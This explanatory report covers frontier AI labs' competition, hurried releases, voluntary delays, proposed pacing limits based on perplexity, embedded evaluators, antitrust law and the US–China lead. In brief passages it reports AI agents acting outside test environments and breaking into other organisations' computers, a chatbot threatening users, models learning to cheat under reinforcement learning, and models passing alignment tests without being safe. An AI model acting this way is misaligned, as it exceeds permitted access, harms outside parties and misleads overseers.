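The labs' standing organisation for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum aims to advance safety research, identify good practice and share knowledge with governments and academics. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing information is the easiest form of cooperation, and the forum cannot make a member delay a release. When the forum started, the linguist Emily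 Bender criticised it as an attempt to avoid regulation.

### Hurried launches

The clearest evidence that competition drove a hasty release comes from Microsoft. When it added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance," referring to Google. Within days the chatbot had threatened users and told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and it limited them to five exchanges. The New York Times later reported an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

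OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The date suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI had Google in mind. The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A spokeswoman replied that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave some testers days instead of the months they had once had, and people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

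In the other two cases, a lab released a model before publishing its model card, the document that describes the model's tests and limits. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the company. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August.

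Late safety reports are weaker evidence of racing than shortened tests. A company may test properly and still be slow to write up the results. Nobody has published an internal message from Google or xAI like the one from Microsoft. But until a company publishes its results, outsiders cannot check whether it did the tests, and rivals cannot know whether it is being careful.

Former employees have made broader accusations. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. Altman agreed with Leike and said OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike then joined Anthropic.

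Anthropic has since had resignations too, including that of Jacob Coxon, who left in September 2026 over safety concerns. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon later spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. People who resign have seen decisions that outsiders cannot, but satisfied employees mostly stay and say little. Leike's complaint was also about products in general, and a company with no rivals could still neglect safety to please customers and investors.

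### Models held back

Labs have sometimes delayed releases voluntarily. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. By waiting, Anthropic probably gave up an early lead, which helps explain why its leaders now distrust pausing unless other labs do too.

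OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before announcing it in March 2023. Compared with the one week it spent testing GPT-4o, this suggests that OpenAI grew less careful as its rivals caught up. The difference may also reflect that GPT-4 was a larger and less predictable advance, and that OpenAI had more experience by 2024. OpenAI was also less cautious with GPT-4 than the six months imply, because the Bing chatbot that misbehaved in February 2023 was already running on it.

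In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a much weaker model, for fear of misuse. Altman wrote in the 2026 principles that this worry was obviously misplaced in retrospect, though it led OpenAI to its strategy of releasing models gradually. A lab that relaxes its precautions after a false alarm may be learning from evidence, but outsiders can find it hard to tell whether it is instead giving in to competition.

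In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public but could still use the model in its own research, so limiting access slows a lab's competitors and customers more than the lab itself.

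Anthropic's latest delay affects development too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. As recently as August, it had said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

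This six-week delay is the best evidence so far that a leading lab will give up time while rivals are close, since nothing in the appendix on competitors appears to have required it. It also came soon after Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company had new shareholders to please. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, which suggests investors did not regard the delay as ruinous. However, Nolan reported that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread over the weekend. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

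## Whether the labs could slow down together

In 2026 lab leaders began to say publicly that AI was moving too fast. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement now has 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the option of slowing down rather than an immediate slowdown, and says that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

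OpenAI paused training twice that year after its agents acted outside their test environments. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

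On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it the same day. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

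His plan has three steps. Each frontier lab would first give embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The only binding commitment is Anthropic's own promise to take the first step. In his November follow-up, Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, along with a broader pacing of frontier development and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

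The first step has moved fastest. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI has also adopted embedded evaluators. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, but not Microsoft. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, put an independent board committee in charge of oversight, and meet regularly to set standards.

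None of these measures limits how fast a company may go, and the accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". OpenAI launched many new products on the day of the signing, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A lab can release models and still be pacing itself, since pacing only means going slower than it could, but outsiders can't tell how fast it would otherwise have gone.

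### Measuring how far a model has come

Labs that want to agree on a limit need a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A language model gives every possible next fragment of a text a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

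In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published for the first time OpenAI's record of its models' loss on internal code kept out of their training data, although he knew it would show competitors where the company stood. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

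Pachocki wants labs to promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the example of a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

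Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A lab at its loss limit could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be the more dangerous path, because rewarding a model for its score can teach it to cheat, whereas training it to predict text better does not do this as directly.

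He also thinks labs could easily game the measure. Each lab tests on its own code, so scores aren't comparable between companies, and a lab could look less advanced by choosing harder text. A shared test would fix this only if no lab could see it, so an outside body would probably have to hold it.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on a general capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and two years under it would delay progress by about one year. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, because labs under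 a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

Kaplan's objections are strongest against a cap based on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Also testing finished models would catch some of the gains from reinforcement learning. Deciding which score should stop a lab is harder, because nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes too dangerous, and the answer could depend on how the lab trains it afterwards.

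### What evaluators can see

METR has six employees in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Earlier reviews had very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

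Anthropic can still remove confidential information from what METR publishes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on evidence it couldn't show.

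This is a particular problem for pacing. Anthropic's rivals are the ones who most need convincing that it has slowed down, and the evidence most likely to convince them may be what Anthropic doesn't want them to have. They would have to trust METR's judgement instead. It helps that METR has shown some independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

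Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because the company invited it. An evaluator who found a breach could publish a warning, which might embarrass the company into stopping, but could not order it to stop.

Auditing may also be premature, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model can do well on an alignment test because it was trained to pass such tests. Evaluators can more easily check simpler facts, such as whether a training run has started or whether a lab waited the 14 days it promised. An agreement on pacing would be easier to verify if it relied on such facts, even though they are only loosely related to danger.

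### Competition law

A joint slowdown might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements by their effect on competition. Labs can therefore tell each other about a newly discovered vulnerability or write a common safety test with fairly little legal risk, provided they don't also exchange prices or product plans. A promise by two labs to hold back their next models for six months looks much more like an agreement to limit output.

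A safety motive might not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' rule against competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Regulators also have reason to distrust companies that say they are cooperating for the public good. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit accusing them of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls.

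Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". Altman thinks labs need not wait for an exemption. Both positions are reasonable because they fit different kinds of cooperation. A lab can set and publish its own limit without any agreement with a rival, and Kaplan says labs could adopt Pachocki's proposal individually. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on the July statement that he would like labs to start designing pacing mechanisms before the government gets involved.

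Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to Altman's approach. In it, firms can pace themselves without a contract because each can see and respond to what the other does. But if one lab offers to stop if another does, and the other accepts, their agreement could violate antitrust law. Congress could exempt such an agreement. The president can also approve voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims. The US government used that power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

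### Whether the labs mean it

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, suspects calls for caution are a business tactic. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that would burden its smaller competitors. He welcomed the accord in 2026, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

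Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, argued in The Atlantic in 2024 that Altman's job was to keep people fixated on an imagined future for AI so that they would overlook its underwhelming present. On that view, warnings about superintelligence are also advertising. The claim that present AI is underwhelming is much less convincing now that models solve famous mathematical problems, but a company with impressive products can still gain from exaggerating what comes next. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a pace that he could do something about himself.

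The labs answer by pointing to sacrifices they have made for caution. OpenAI cites its September pause, and Anthropic cites its delayed training run. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept warning about the risks even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. These sacrifices are better evidence than essays, but the labs' behaviour has been mixed. Basu noted that on the day of the White House signing, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market debut until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents started breaking into other organisations' computers.

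Sacks's suspicion has some basis in the economics. A shared limit on the pace of development would protect the leading labs from one another, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. A slowdown could still be worthwhile, but these incentives are a reason for someone other than the leading labs to set the limits and check compliance, since a well-enforced rule would work on a company whatever its motives.

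### China and the size of the lead

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In his view, America's lead over China therefore limits how far American labs can slow down unless China slows too. The basic sum is simple. If the leader cuts its speed by a fraction s and its rival carries on as before, a lead of L months lasts for

T = L/s months.

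If American labs had a six-month lead over China and slowed down by 25%, they would make 18 months' worth of progress in two years, and China would just have caught up. With a three-month lead, the same slowdown would let China catch up in one year.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Amodei's extra year would use up twelve months of lead, however gradually the labs took it. That would leave the United States nine months behind China by Raschka's figure, and five or six by Epoch AI's. Even the six months that Aschenbrenner would allow a leader for fixing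 a safety problem is twice the lead Raschka calculated.

The true lead may be longer, because American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, though Chinese labs may be holding models back too. The calculation also assumes that a follower keeps its speed when the leader slows, which is doubtful if the follower learns from the leader's products. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The more Chinese labs depend on American ones in this way, the more an American slowdown would slow them too. However, a lab whose model weights were stolen could lose its whole lead at once.

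Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which could lengthen the US lead and so allow a longer slowdown. But China may be less willing to join an agreement while the United States is trying to hold it back.

The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 showed how labs may behave when the lead looks small. The Chinese company released the model's weights, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, previewed only four months earlier, on several math and coding tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call. It weakened the belief that America had plenty of time. Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's previous model was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that export controls now mattered more.

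Many China specialists doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. Selina Xu, a researcher on Chinese AI, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued in The New York Times in August 2025 that China cared less about AGI than about putting existing AI to use. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that month, fits this view, as it aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University disagree, describing state-backed research into other routes to AGI in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025). Chinese companies also have their own ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence.

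In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments to test their models for dangers, secure them and be more open about them. These commitments resemble the ones American labs made to the White House in 2023, and they don't commit any company to slowing down. A Chinese lab that wanted to join a slowdown would also need its government's agreement, or at least its tolerance.

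The two governments have made a small start. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, he and Trump reached an understanding that included steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and towards further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps. A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it would not reduce the pressure to be first. Trump has refused to slow American development, and days after the visit he promised not to "stifle" the technology.

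Others have proposed going beyond an agreement between companies. Hassabis has suggested a "CERN for AGI", in which countries would do the final research together, as physicists do at the European laboratory CERN. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead propose deterrence, with each state ready to sabotage any rival's project that seemed about to give that rival sole control of superintelligence.
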